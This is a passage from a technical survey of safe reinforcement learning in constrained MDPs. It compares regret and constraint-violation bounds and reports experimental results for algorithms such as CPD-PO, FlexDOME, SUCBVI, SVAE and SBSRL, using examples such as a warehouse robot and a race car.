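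With several constraints, the proof can bound each constraint's violation only if λ_max is much higher than the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The bound contains a term of order 1/λ_max and another of order τ·λ_max. Müller and colleagues set τ = T^(−1/7) and let λ_max grow as T^(1/14), which makes both terms of order T^(−1/14) per episode. With a suitable step size, the estimation errors have the same order. Over T episodes, strong regret and hard violation are therefore both of order T^(13/14), or about T^0.93.

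This rate is barely sublinear. To reduce the bound on average violation by a factor of ten, the learner needs about 100 trillion times as many episodes. For a million episodes, the prescribed τ is 0.139. In the three-action problem, this τ leads to a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.14 per episode, which is no better than the undamped swings. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit takes many episodes to appear with these settings. They tuned the settings by hand for their simulations, in which the damped learner's violations died out while the ordinary learner's continued.

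### A price with two values: CPD-PO

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached order √T for both strong regret and hard violation by changing how the learner sets the price. Their algorithm, CPD-PO (Constrained Primal-Dual Policy Optimization), does not adjust it gradually. After each episode, it checks whether the policy it has just played passes the optimistic cost test. If so, the price for that episode is 0. If not, it is

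Λ = (H + 1)/ρ.

The price has no memory, so it can't build up while the policy is slow to respond. In the three-action problem Λ is 4, and the learner in effect maximises

p − 4·max{0, 0.8p − 0.5}.

This rises until p = 0.625 and then falls steeply. The best allowed policy is now the unique maximum, whereas at the constant penalty rate of 1.25 it tied with every other mixture of Idle and Work.

A short argument shows why errors cannot cancel. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the costs, and for each episode define the gap

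g_t = R(π⋆) − R(π_t) + Λ·max{0, C(π_t) − α}.

A safe policy cannot earn more than π⋆, so its gap is at least 0. An unsafe policy can earn more, but by at most its excess cost times the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is at most H/ρ. Its gap is therefore at least 1/ρ times its excess cost. For example, always playing Work earns 0.375 more than the best allowed policy but incurs a penalty of 1.2, so its gap is 0.825. Because no gap is negative, a bound on their sum limits both strong regret and hard violation. The policy updates keep this sum to order √T. Unknown costs add the usual estimation errors, whose sum is also of order √T.

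Since the penalty weight on violations can change sharply between episodes, the policy algorithm must handle arbitrarily changing rewards. Stradi and colleagues use an existing algorithm, PO-DB, which updates the policy state by state and doesn't require solving an optimization problem over occupancy measures.

The designer has to supply an estimate of ρ. If it is too high, Λ may be too low to enforce the limit, and the learner may gain more reward from violating it than it loses in penalties. If the estimate is too low, the penalties are larger than necessary. When ρ = 0.01 and H = 1, Λ is 200, so a single overestimated cost can outweigh the reward of many episodes. The guarantee also applies only to totals, not to the final policy.

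### Decaying margins: FlexDOME

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, combines a shrinking margin with regularisation. In the damped three-action example, the policy settled 0.012 above the limit. Lowering the threshold by slightly more than this would make it safe. FlexDOME does so in every episode, with a margin ε_t that shrinks as the learner's errors shrink. Once the margin is small enough for some policy to meet the stricter threshold, the violation in episode t is at most

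max{0, e_t + (4H/ρ)·τ_t − ε_t},

where e_t covers the remaining swings and the estimation errors. OptPess-PrimalDual only needed the sum of its margins to exceed the sum of its errors. Here the margin has to exceed the error in each single episode, or at least all but keep up with it, because later slack no longer counts.

With a step size of t^(−5/6) and τ_t = t^(−1/6), the errors shrink as t^(−1/6), and Zuo and colleagues let the margin shrink at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Hard violation is then near-constant, growing at most as a power of log T. But the learner gives up reward in proportion to the margin, so strong regret grows as the sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes, which is of order T^(5/6). Changing the decay rates within the same scheme would not reduce it to √T.

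FlexDOME also has a guarantee for its final policy, known as last-iterate convergence. With constant settings chosen for an accuracy ε, the learner's current policy is within order ε of the best reward and does not violate the limit after on the order of log(1/ε)/ε⁴ episodes.

The table compares the rates under the strong measures, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Learner | Strong regret | Hard violation | Average strong regret at T = 1 million | Average at T = 1 trillion |
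|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| CPD-PO | √T | √T | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | near-constant | 0.1 | 0.01 |

All three learners set their highest price according to ρ, so the designer needs at least a lower estimate of it.

The constant in FlexDOME's violation bound can be very large, because the bound allows a violation of up to H in every episode until the margin has fallen to ρ/2. The prescribed margin starts at several times √(H³), multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. Even if that constant and the logarithm are set to 1, the margin in the three-action problem takes about nine million episodes to fall to ρ/2 = 0.25. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, but the theorem does not cover margins that small.

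The final policy can apparently converge faster, at least when the learner does not have to explore. Lu and colleagues study discounted problems and count evaluations of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves it most. If the learner makes K policy updates for each penalty update, it needs on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) evaluations to bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraints. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.375 for K = 3. Müller and colleagues had an exponent of 10 for episodes of fixed length. Lu and colleagues' result does not bound regret or violation during learning.

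### How many episodes suffice for one good policy

A designer who trains a robot in a simulator may not care what happens during training, as long as the policy at the end is good. The relevant measure is then sample complexity, the number of episodes after which the learner can return a policy of a given quality with high probability. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, determine it for two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may earn up to ε less than the best allowed policy and exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may lose up to ε in reward but must satisfy the limit. Up to logarithms, the numbers of episodes are of order

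- S·A·H³/ε² for relaxed feasibility;
- S·A·H⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ρ = 2 and ε = 1, the rates give 3.2 million episodes if a small violation is allowed and 320 million if it is not. Neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The first equals the lower bound for problems without constraints, so when a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds essentially nothing to the number of episodes needed.

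Their learner also uses a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty between episodes, inside its estimated model. It repeatedly computes the best policy for the current penalty and then updates the penalty, and it plays the mixture of all these policies for one episode. At the end, it returns the mixture of everything it has played. The expected reward of a mixture is the average of its parts, so the returned policy's loss equals Regret/T, and its excess cost is at most the soft violation divided by T. Soft violation is enough here because only the average policy matters, so oscillation does not weaken the guarantee. However, using the returned policy requires drawing one of its parts for each run.

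The same conversion explains why strict feasibility takes more episodes. The learner's average error after T episodes is of order √(S·A·H³/T). For the relaxed goal, this error has to fall to about ε. For the strict goal, the learner lowers the threshold by Δ = ρε/(2H), and the error has to fall below Δ so that the returned policy stays within the real limit. That takes on the order of H²/ρ² times as many episodes. A larger Δ would shorten the training but lose too much reward, since the stricter threshold can lower the best attainable reward by up to H·Δ/ρ, which is ε/2 for the chosen Δ.

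Converting a sample-complexity guarantee back into a regret guarantee loses more, because a sample-complexity guarantee does not limit what the learner does before it returns a policy. A learner that uses the episodes before that point to explore and then plays the returned policy is an explore-first learner, with a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

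## Constraints at every step: SUCBVI and SVAE

A limit on expected cost is too weak when a single bad step can do irreversible harm. It allows a route that ends in a serious crash on one run in ten, as long as the average cost over all runs is low enough. Under the step-wise limit of Xiong and colleagues, a policy is safe only if it has zero probability of reaching a state whose mean cost exceeds α_step.

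### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose each run of the warehouse robot has three steps, and α_step is 0.2. From the entrance, the robot can go to the aisle or drive up a ramp to a landing.

| Step | Place | Mean cost | Where its actions lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance | 0 | Aisle: to the aisle. Ramp: to the landing |
| 2 | Aisle | 0 | Both actions: to the dock |
| 2 | Landing | 0 | Brake: to the dock (90%) or the shelves (10%). Turn: to the shelves |
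| 3 | Dock | 0 | End of the run |
| 3 | Shelves | 1 | End of the run |

The landing has no cost. If the robot always takes the ramp and brakes, it averages 0.1 collisions per run, within the limit of 0.4 used earlier. But once it reaches the landing, no action is certain to keep it out of the shelves.

A backward calculation finds such traps. At the last step, a place is unsafe if its cost exceeds the limit, and here only the shelves are unsafe. At each earlier step, an action is safe if it can lead only to safe places, and a place is safe if its cost is within the limit and it has at least one safe action. Both actions on the landing can lead to the shelves, so the landing is unsafe, and so is taking the ramp at the entrance. The safe places and actions form the safe subgraph, which here contains only the route through the aisle. A safe policy exists exactly when the starting place is safe.

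The calculation ignores how likely a danger is. If braking failed only once in a million runs, the landing would still count as unsafe. Hardly any action in a real warehouse completely rules out a collision, so the designer has to leave the remotest dangers out of the model for a safe policy to exist.

In return, planning becomes easier. After removing the unsafe actions, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem without constraints, so it does not need a linear program. It also does not need a random policy, because mixing a risky policy with a safe one no longer helps.

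### SUCBVI: safe until the data show otherwise

The learner does not know the costs or where each action can lead. SUCBVI, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, adds the backward calculation to UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm for problems without constraints. Before each episode, the learner

1. computes a lower confidence bound on the cost of each state, and labels the state unsafe only if this bound exceeds α_step;
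2. works backwards to find the safe actions, using these labels and the next states it has recorded for each action so far;
3. plans for the highest optimistic reward, using only actions that still count as safe. In a state that has none left, it ignores cost and picks the action with the highest optimistic reward.

It then plays the policy and adds any new next states to its records. An untried action has no recorded next states, so it counts as safe.

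After n visits to a state, the half-width of the cost interval is √(2 ln(ST/δ)/n). For the robot's five places, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, this is 6.33/√n. If the observed average cost at the shelves is exactly 1, the lower bound there exceeds 0.2 after 63 collisions. The learner needs this many because the interval allows for very noisy cost readings. If the learner has always braked on the landing, these collisions take about 630 runs. It then removes Brake but may still try Turn, which leads to one more collision. The next backward calculation removes Turn, and with it the landing and the ramp. The total step-wise violation is 64 × 0.8, or about 51.

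### Bounds for SUCBVI

With high probability, every state and action that the learner has ruled out is truly unsafe. The best safe policy therefore always remains a candidate, and the usual optimism argument bounds the regret by order H²·√(SAT), up to logarithms. (The theorem in the paper gives a bound smaller by a factor of √H. The algorithm counts visits separately for each step, however, and with separate counts the proof leads to the larger bound, which is also the one in the abstract.)

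Violations have two causes. The learner may visit an unsafe state that it has not yet ruled out. The state's cost then exceeds the limit by at most two half-widths, and over all visits these excesses add up to order √(SHT). Or an action may lead to a next state that the learner has never recorded for it, which can put the robot in a place with no way out. The rest of that episode adds at most H to the violation. This can happen at most S²AH times, because each surprise adds an entry to the records. Total violation is thus of order

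√(SHT) + S²AH².

With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the constant term is 16 million, and the other term overtakes it only after about 128 billion episodes.

A better bound holds if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a gap g > 0. The learner rules out an unsafe state after about 8 ln(ST/δ)/g² visits, and each visit adds to the violation in proportion to the excess. The total violation is of order S/g + S²AH², which depends on T only through logarithms. With finitely many states, any fixed problem has a positive gap, so violation nearly stops growing in long runs. The √T term matters when the gap is tiny compared with the length of the run.

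The three-action problem shows how a per-step limit differs from an expected-cost limit, which the optimistic learner exceeded in every episode. With α_step = 0.5, Work and Decoy break the limit whenever the learner plays them, so the best allowed policy is Idle. With the half-widths of the earlier optimistic run, a learner that removes unsafe actions removes Work after about 106 episodes. Its violation stays at about 32 from then on, while the earlier learner's reached 4,880 after a million episodes. But it earns nothing after removing Work, while the earlier learner earned about 0.63 per episode.

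### Exploring without rewards

Xiong and colleagues also study a learner that explores before it sees any rewards. Their SRF-UCRL algorithm explores where its estimates are most uncertain, taking only actions that still count as safe, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough. For any reward function it is then given, it can compute a policy that loses at most ε in reward and has an expected step-wise violation of at most ε per episode. For small ε, exploration takes on the order of H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Violation during exploration has the same bound as for SUCBVI.

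If a learner explored this way for n episodes and then committed to the computed policy, its loss in each later episode would be of order 1/√n. The calculation for the explore-first learner would again give regret of order T^(2/3), but now the constraint violation would be of that order too.

### Why both quantities reach √T

The violation bound for SUCBVI has the best possible dependence on S and T. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a tree of choices that leads to one of n final states, where the learner stays for the last two thirds of the episode. The cost limit at each step is 0.5. One final state has a cost of 0.5 and earns nothing. The others earn 1 per step and have a cost of 0.5 + Δ. In some versions of the problem, one of these has a cost of 0.5 instead, so it is safe.

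A learner that avoids the profitable states never violates the limit, but it loses all the reward if one of them is safe. If it visits them and none is safe, every visit adds to the violation. The proof sets Δ to order √(n/(HT)), which is too small for the learner to tell in T episodes whether one of the states is safe. With 101 final states, 20 steps spent in the chosen one and a million episodes, Δ is about 0.0011, and a learner that spends half of its episodes in unsafe states has a violation of about 11,000.

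The theorem covers every learner whose expected regret is at most HT/24 in all problems. This bound is linear in T, so accepting a small constant loss per episode does not avoid the violation. Telling the learner that the unprofitable state is safe would not help either, even if that state's cost were 0, because slack in one state cannot offset an excess in another. By contrast, S-OPS uses this kind of slack to avoid violations under an expected-cost limit.

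A second theorem concerns regret, which is of order √T in the worst case even for learners without constraints. Xiong and colleagues construct problems where the constraint causes this regret, rather than the rewards alone. The learner again chooses among final states, each of which leads to a reward of 1 per step with a probability near 50% and otherwise to no reward. Another action always leads to an unsafe state, which earns slightly more on average than any of the final states.

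For a million episodes and two final states, suitable values are a 50.1% chance of the reward in one state and either 50% or 50.2% in the other. The unsafe state earns 0.532. A learner that ignores the constraint can recognise this advantage of about 0.03 after on the order of 1,000 trials, so its total regret is only about 30. A learner that has to avoid the unsafe state must instead tell 50% from 50.2%, which takes on the order of a million trials and leads to regret of order √T, or 1,000. (These figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of H.) The constraint makes the problem harder because it rules out the state whose advantage is easy to detect.

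The general form of the theorem holds for any a between 0 and 1. Regret without the constraint is of order T^((1−a)/2), while every learner with expected violation of order T^(1−a) has regret of order √(SH²T) in at least one of the problems.

Safety and efficiency therefore conflict, but only to a limited extent. A learner with low regret must incur violation of order √T in some problems, and a learner with low violation must incur regret of order √T in some problems. SUCBVI keeps both at order √T in every problem, so neither has to grow linearly to keep the other under control.

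### SVAE: separate estimates for safety and reward

These rates describe the hardest problems, and many problems are easier. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) proposes SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), whose regret bound depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. Costs may now depend on the action and the step as well as the state.

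SVAE separates learning which actions are safe from learning which of them earn most. An explore-first learner would do one after the other, while SVAE does both in every episode. It finds candidate safe actions backwards, much as SUCBVI does, then plans for the highest optimistic reward among them. For this planning, it adds a bonus to each reward estimate of order

√(V/n) + H/n,

up to logarithms, where V is the observed variance of the reward and of the future reward after the action. If an action always leads to the same total reward, V is 0 and the bonus shrinks as 1/n. Such bonuses add up to order log T instead of √T.

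For costs, SVAE uses confidence intervals whose width does not depend on the variance. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and an action costs 0.52 on 95% of visits and 0 otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.494, so it is safe. But there is about a 60% chance that the first ten observed costs are all 0.52, which makes their sample variance 0. An interval whose width depended only on that variance would have zero width, and the learner would wrongly remove the action as unsafe.

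### The cost of identifying unsafe actions

With high probability, the regret of SVAE is at most of order

√(SAH·min{V_Σ, T·Var⋆}) + S·√(AH³·min{T, J}) + S²AH²,

up to logarithms. Var⋆ is the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy, and V_Σ is the variance that the learner encounters during the run, counted in each episode up to its first unsafe action. J is the identification cost, which measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions that a safe policy could come across.

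The identification cost of an action that exceeds the limit by g is 1/g². If an action is unsafe only because of a possible next state, its identification cost is the sum of the costs of all actions in that state, divided by the probability of getting there. If there are several such states, the smallest result counts. In the robot's problem, both actions at the shelves exceed the limit by 0.8, so each has an identification cost of 1.56. Turn always leads to the shelves, so its cost is their sum, 3.1. Brake leads there on only one run in ten, so its cost is ten times as high, 31.3. The ramp's cost is the sum of the costs of Turn and Brake, so J is 34.4. If braking failed only once in a thousand runs, J would be about 3,100. A rarer danger takes longer to identify, although each run is less likely to end in a collision.

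Zuo and colleagues tested this on a problem with a similar trap, in which one of two actions has a higher reward but leads with probability p to a state with no safe action. When they reduced p from 0.40 to 0.05, the average number of times the learner took this action before ruling it out rose from 117 to 932. It still entered the trap about 46 times, and its violation remained at 9.3. When they reduced the trap's excess over the limit from 0.3 to 0.1, with p at 0.2, visits to the trap rose from 26 to 214 and violation from 7.8 to 21.4.

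The proof shows why mistakes about safety do not make regret linear. The learner takes an unsafe action in at most order J episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If J exceeds T, this bound allows unsafe actions in every episode. But the learner chooses an unsafe action only if its optimistic reward is at least as high as that of the best safe policy. Any shortfall in true reward comes from estimation errors, which shrink as the learner revisits states, so the total loss is of order √T.

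In the worst case, SVAE's regret bound is S·√(AH³T), which is larger than SUCBVI's if there are more states than steps. SVAE has the advantage when J is moderate and safe policies have predictable rewards. If Var⋆ is 0, its regret in any fixed problem grows only as a power of log T. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains both Var⋆ and J, so some regret from finding out what is safe is unavoidable even when safe rewards are perfectly predictable. The upper and lower bounds match in the variance term, but the upper bound's identification term is larger by a factor of H·√S. Violation is at most of order H·√(SAT) + S²AH², and for a fixed gap there is again a nearly constant bound.

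In a simulated navigation task on a 5 × 5 grid, SVAE had 45% less regret than SUCBVI after 10,000 episodes, counting only episodes that earned less than the best safe policy. Its violation was 8% lower. For these tests, Zuo and colleagues reduced SVAE's reward bonuses to 0.03% of their theoretical size and the cost intervals to 30%, so the theorems do not cover the versions they ran.

### How a constraint can make rewards easier to learn

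A constraint can also remove sources of randomness. In another test problem by Zuo and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5, and three others each lead to one of two states with equal probability:

| Action | Rewards in the two states | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.4 or 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.25 or 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.0225 |
| Uneven | 0.1 or 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

The costs allow two actions, the one that earns 0.5 and one of the other three. If they allow Uneven, Var⋆ is 0.09. If they allow Even, Var⋆ is 0 because the next state, though still random, makes no difference to the reward. The rewards and the transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Var⋆ is also 0 if the costs remove every random action from the safe subgraph and the rewards themselves are not random.

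In general, the variance due to random transitions is at most a quarter of B·D², where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and D is the largest difference in future reward between the possible next states. For Uneven, B is 1 and D is 0.6, so the bound is 0.09, which equals the variance in the table.

Even when the costs allow Uneven, the learner may encounter little of this variance. In the simulations, it soon settled on the action that always earns 0.5, and V_Σ was about 0.3% of T·Var⋆. The regret bound uses the smaller of V_Σ and T·Var⋆.

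### Aggressive exploration and known safe actions

SUCBVI and SVAE need a finite list of states. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, propose LSVI-AE for linear CMDPs with F features and possibly infinitely many states. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the learner does not have to know which action it is. This assumption excludes traps like the landing, so the learner does not need to calculate backward to find them.

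In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

optimistic future reward − Z × max{0, optimistic cost − α_step}.

The penalty weight Z rises with every observed excess and is at least about t in episode t. Unlike the multiplier in an ordinary primal-dual method, it never falls after safe steps, so it cannot oscillate, and the method does not need Slater's condition.

A safe action has no penalty, and an unsafe action's estimated reward can exceed a safe one's by at most H. In episode t, the learner therefore never picks an action whose optimistic cost exceeds the limit by more than about H/t. With 20 steps per episode, this margin is 0.2 in episode 100 and 0.002 in episode 10,000. Early in the run, the learner may take actions that already look unsafe if their estimated reward is high enough. Wei and colleagues call this aggressive exploration and argue that early risks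 make most later episodes safer. This argument is weak in settings where a single early mistake is fatal. Regret is of order H²·√(F³T), and step-wise violation is of order H·√(FT) if costs are linear in the features.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) avoid early violations by assuming that the learner knows a safe action in every state. Wei and colleagues report that their method's regret has the same order as LSVI-AE's. Every step is safe with high probability. The method also requires linear costs and a learner that can move gradually from the known safe action towards any other.

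For example, suppose a robot can stand still at no cost, and the cost of driving is proportional to its speed. The cost at full speed is unknown but at most 1. If α_step is 0.2, driving at a fifth of full speed is certainly safe, and the robot can use the cost it observes there to work out the cost of higher speeds. The lower bound on violation does not apply here, because in its hard problems observing the cost of one final state gives no information about the others. Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025) also start from known safe behaviour, and study non-convex feature spaces.

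A robot at the warehouse entrance cannot test the ramp by taking a fifth of that action. It also cannot infer from the aisle's safety whether the landing is safe, so it must either stay off the ramp or risk collisions to find out.

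## What experiments show about safety during learning

Even with all constants set to 1, many of the bounds in the previous sections exceed the most that a learner could lose in a run of realistic length, so they say little about how safe a learner is in its first few thousand episodes. Experiments can show this if they record costs throughout training, not only for the final policy, because a learner whose final policy respects the limit may have broken it thousands of times during training.

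### Small problems with exact answers

In a problem with a few dozen states, experimenters can compute the best safe policy exactly and measure regret and violation against it. Bura and colleagues did this for DOPE and three other learners, running each one 20 times. DOPE and OptPess-LP started from the best policy for a limit one-fifth of the real one. OptCMDP, which is optimistic about costs, started without a safe policy. AlwaysSafe, an earlier heuristic without a regret bound, constructs its own safe policy, but only in problems where the features that matter for safety can be separated from the rest.

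The curves have the shapes that the theorems predict. In the media-streaming problem, OptCMDP's regret levelled off even sooner than DOPE's, but its violations were large. DOPE and OptPess-LP had none. On the three-state problem, AlwaysSafe also avoided violations, but its regret did not slow to √T growth within the run. Twenty runs without a violation are weak evidence about rare failures, because a learner that broke the limit in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of achieving this.

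Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI, their learner for step-wise limits, on a grid with 25 states and four actions. Each state has a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit is 0.5. Over 20,000 episodes, they compared SUCBVI with UCBVI, which ignores costs, and with three learners for expected-cost limits. The average rewards settled at three different levels. SUCBVI approached the highest reward attainable by a policy that never enters an unsafe state. The expected-cost learners approached the highest reward attainable with an expected cost of 0.5 per episode, and UCBVI approached the highest reward attainable without any limit.

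An expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows a learner to enter an unsafe state in every second episode. This alone would produce a step-wise violation of 5,000 over the run, so the expected-cost learners did badly on a measure they were not designed for. Xiong and colleagues did not plot regret, which is of little use for judging learners that break the step limit.

### SVAE on a grid

Zuo and colleagues report numbers as well as curves for SVAE. Their learner crosses a 5 × 5 grid from left to right in episodes of 20 steps, with a cost limit of 0.6 per step. The direct route crosses a boundary where moves have an average cost of 0.7 to 0.85, so a safe learner has to go around it. Moves fail to go in the intended direction 5% to 20% of the time. The table shows averages over eight randomly generated grids, with five runs on each, after 10,000 episodes. Strong regret counts only episodes that earned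 less than the best safe policy. MVP-V learns without constraints, and the safety filter removes actions that the data have shown to be unsafe.

| Learner | Regret | Strong regret | Step-wise violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAE | −2,406 | 1,428 | 1,426 |
| SUCBVI | 150 | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V with safety filter | 45,989 | 46,756 | 3,005 |
| MVP-V | 31,238 | 34,020 | 2,816 |

SVAE's negative regret is a warning sign because SVAE could earn more than the best safe policy only by breaking the limit. In its last 500 episodes, it earned 10.55 per episode, compared with 10.48 for the best safe policy. Its expected violation had fallen from 0.383 per episode in the first 500 episodes but was still 0.047 in the last 500. MVP-V without the filter ended with a higher reward, 11.21, and a larger violation, 0.296 per episode, so choosing by final reward alone would have selected the least safe of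 these policies.

Adding the safety filter to MVP-V did not reduce its total violation. A likely reason is that this learner explored for much longer, judging by its loss of about 44% of the reward the best safe policy would have earned. A filter removes an action only after enough bad experiences with it, and a learner that keeps exploring keeps having them in new places.

The backward calculation, which traces danger from later states to earlier actions, greatly reduced violation in a separate test. In this test, the branch with the higher reward leads, after three steps, to a state where both actions are unsafe. Once SVAE had learned this, it never entered the branch again, and its total violation was 12. A version without the backward calculation identified the two unsafe actions but entered the branch another 9,910 times on average, which raised its total violation to 1,994.

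The measured violations are far below the bounds. On the navigation grid, SVAE accumulated a violation of 1,426, while its bound is about 1,020,000 with constants and logarithms set to 1. No learner could accumulate more than 50,000 there. SUCBVI's violation is also far below its bound on the grid of Xiong and colleagues, where the bound's constant term exceeds the largest possible violation when episodes have more than four steps.

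The intervals behind the bounds are also much wider than necessary. SVAE scaled its cost intervals to 30% of their full width, so they reach a given width with 9% of the data. Reducing the reward bonus to 0.03% divides the number of visits needed by 11 million for the part of the bonus that shrinks as 1/√n.

Zuo and colleagues chose these settings from 18 candidates on separate grids, and rejected any that removed a truly safe action or caused too much violation. They checked this using the true costs, which the designer of a real robot does not have.

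### Exploring first on Martian terrain

All these learners keep separate statistics for each state, so they learn nothing about a state's costs from visiting its neighbours. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume instead that safety changes gradually with distance. In their example, a rover has a model of how it moves but not of which terrain is safe. It starts from a few places known to be safe and must stay on safe ground at every step.

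The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm separates exploration from optimisation. The rover first visits places at the edge of the region it has certified as safe, starting with those whose safety is most uncertain. It certifies a new place only if it can both reach it and return from it through safe terrain. When uncertainty is small enough throughout the certified region, the rover stops exploring and pursues reward there.

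Murali and colleagues report that CoLSAFE-MDP caused no safety violations on artificial grids or real Martian terrain data. With it, the rover found nearly three times as many safe places as with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict an unknown function and how uncertain each prediction is. CoLSAFE-MDP also needed much less computing time, because it takes the same time for each new observation, while a Gaussian process needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as much data.

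The method estimates the safety of a place by averaging observations within a radius λ. If safety changes by at most L per unit of distance, the half-width of the estimate's confidence interval is Lλ plus a noise term. More data reduce only the noise term, so the rover may never certify a place whose safety is just above the threshold. If the best route leads through such a place, the rover loses reward on every later trip. The explore-first learner with a fixed data set had linear regret for the same reason.

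The safety guarantee depends on knowing L. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the rover's current position is known to have a safety value of at least 0.8, and the rover uses L = 0.1 per metre. It then certifies everything within three metres as safe. If safety can actually fall by 0.2 per metre, a place two metres away may have a value of only 0.4, which is below the threshold.

### Sampling possible worlds: SBSRL

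Many robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously in dozens of dimensions, so a grid is no longer practical. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy and often to model the environment. Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) brought expected-cost limits to this field, and Safety Gym (2019) added simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts Constrained Policy Optimization among the methods that ensure safety only once learning has converged. Its algorithm, SBSRL, is meant to keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode.

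The learner does not know the function that determines the machine's next state from its present state and action. A cautious learner would test each policy against the worst function that is consistent with the data, but this is usually too hard to compute. SBSRL draws M functions at random from a Gaussian process instead, and treats each as a possible world. Before each episode, it

1. clips the sampled functions to the range that the data still allow;
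2. considers only policies whose expected cost is at most α − Δ in all M worlds, where Δ is a safety allowance;
3. also requires the policy to visit states and actions about which the model is uncertain, up to a prescribed total;
4. plays the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that remain.

When no policy meets the third condition, the learner has nothing important left to explore. It drops that condition and returns the best policy that passes the safety test.

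The guarantee rests on at least one sampled world being close to the real one. If each draw has a probability p of lying within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere, then all M draws miss with probability (1 − p)^M, which has to be at most δ. The allowance Δ covers the remaining difference. For episodes of H steps, a state with n coordinates, costs of at most C_max per step and noise of standard deviation σ, it is

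Δ = ζ·√n·H²·C_max/σ.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy played is then within the limit. Vignola and colleagues also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy that earns at most ε less than the best policy the learner can reach safely. A policy is reachable if a continuous path of policies, all within the limit by some margin, connects it to a policy that was safe from the start. They assume that the learner initially knows enough to certify such a starting policy with a margin. The theorem does not bound regret during learning.

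These constants are loose as well. With H = 100, four coordinates, C_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, the allowance is 200,000ζ. To keep it at 1, a sampled function would have to be within 0.000005 of the real one everywhere. The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If a draw has a 10% chance of being close in each coordinate, its chance of being close in all seven is one in ten million, and with δ = 0.01 the learner needs about 46 million samples.

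In their experiments with Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues used 30 draws. For δ = 0.01, that would be enough only if each draw had at least a 14% chance of being close to the truth everywhere.

### SBSRL in simulation

SBSRL nevertheless met the safety limit in every episode of two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. It also reached nearly the best possible return over five runs of each task. A version that tested policies only against the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Accounting for the model's uncertainty therefore matters for safety even when the average prediction is good enough to earn a high return.

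The main experiments drew new random errors at every time step, which the theorem does not cover. In a comparison on the same tasks, neither this shortcut nor the method from the proof had any safety violations. A third method, which draws new functions after each episode, had some in the cart task. The published figures for its largest excess over the limit of 1.5, a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.057, are consistent with only one of five runs exceeding the limit, by about 0.13.

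ActSafe, an earlier safe learner, starts by exploring for a fixed number of episodes without regard to reward, then stops exploring. On the pendulum task, SBSRL approached the best return faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes. SBSRL departs from the most rewarding policy only when that policy would provide too little information, and in the first episode it was already informative enough. The comparison covered one task with five runs, so it does not show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

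For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks that each predict the machine's behaviour. They compared this version with MBPO, which uses the same kind of ensemble without extra caution about costs, and SOOPER, which falls back on a safe policy when necessary. They used five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. All three methods began with models or policies trained on the same recorded data. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of five starting points.

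SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the safe alternatives, while MBPO exceeded the limit in some tasks. In the cart task, using more than five networks kept SBSRL further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward. These results are shown as curves, without a table of total costs.

### A race car on real hardware

The same version of SBSRL also learned to drive a remote-controlled race car. The car has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, and a motion-capture system tracks it 60 times per second. Measurements and controls arrive with a delay, so the learner also receives recent measurements and commands, for a total input of 45 numbers. The cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 per episode, which allows light contact with the tyres.

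Before training, Vignola and colleagues recorded 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but slow policy. SBSRL then learned on the real car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its reward rose above the initial policy's, and its cost stayed within the limit during training. The version that relied on the networks' average prediction had higher costs. This is direct evidence that a neural-network learner can improve its policy on a real machine without first crashing it many times, though it comes from one car, one track and three runs.

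### Falling back on a prior policy: SOOPER

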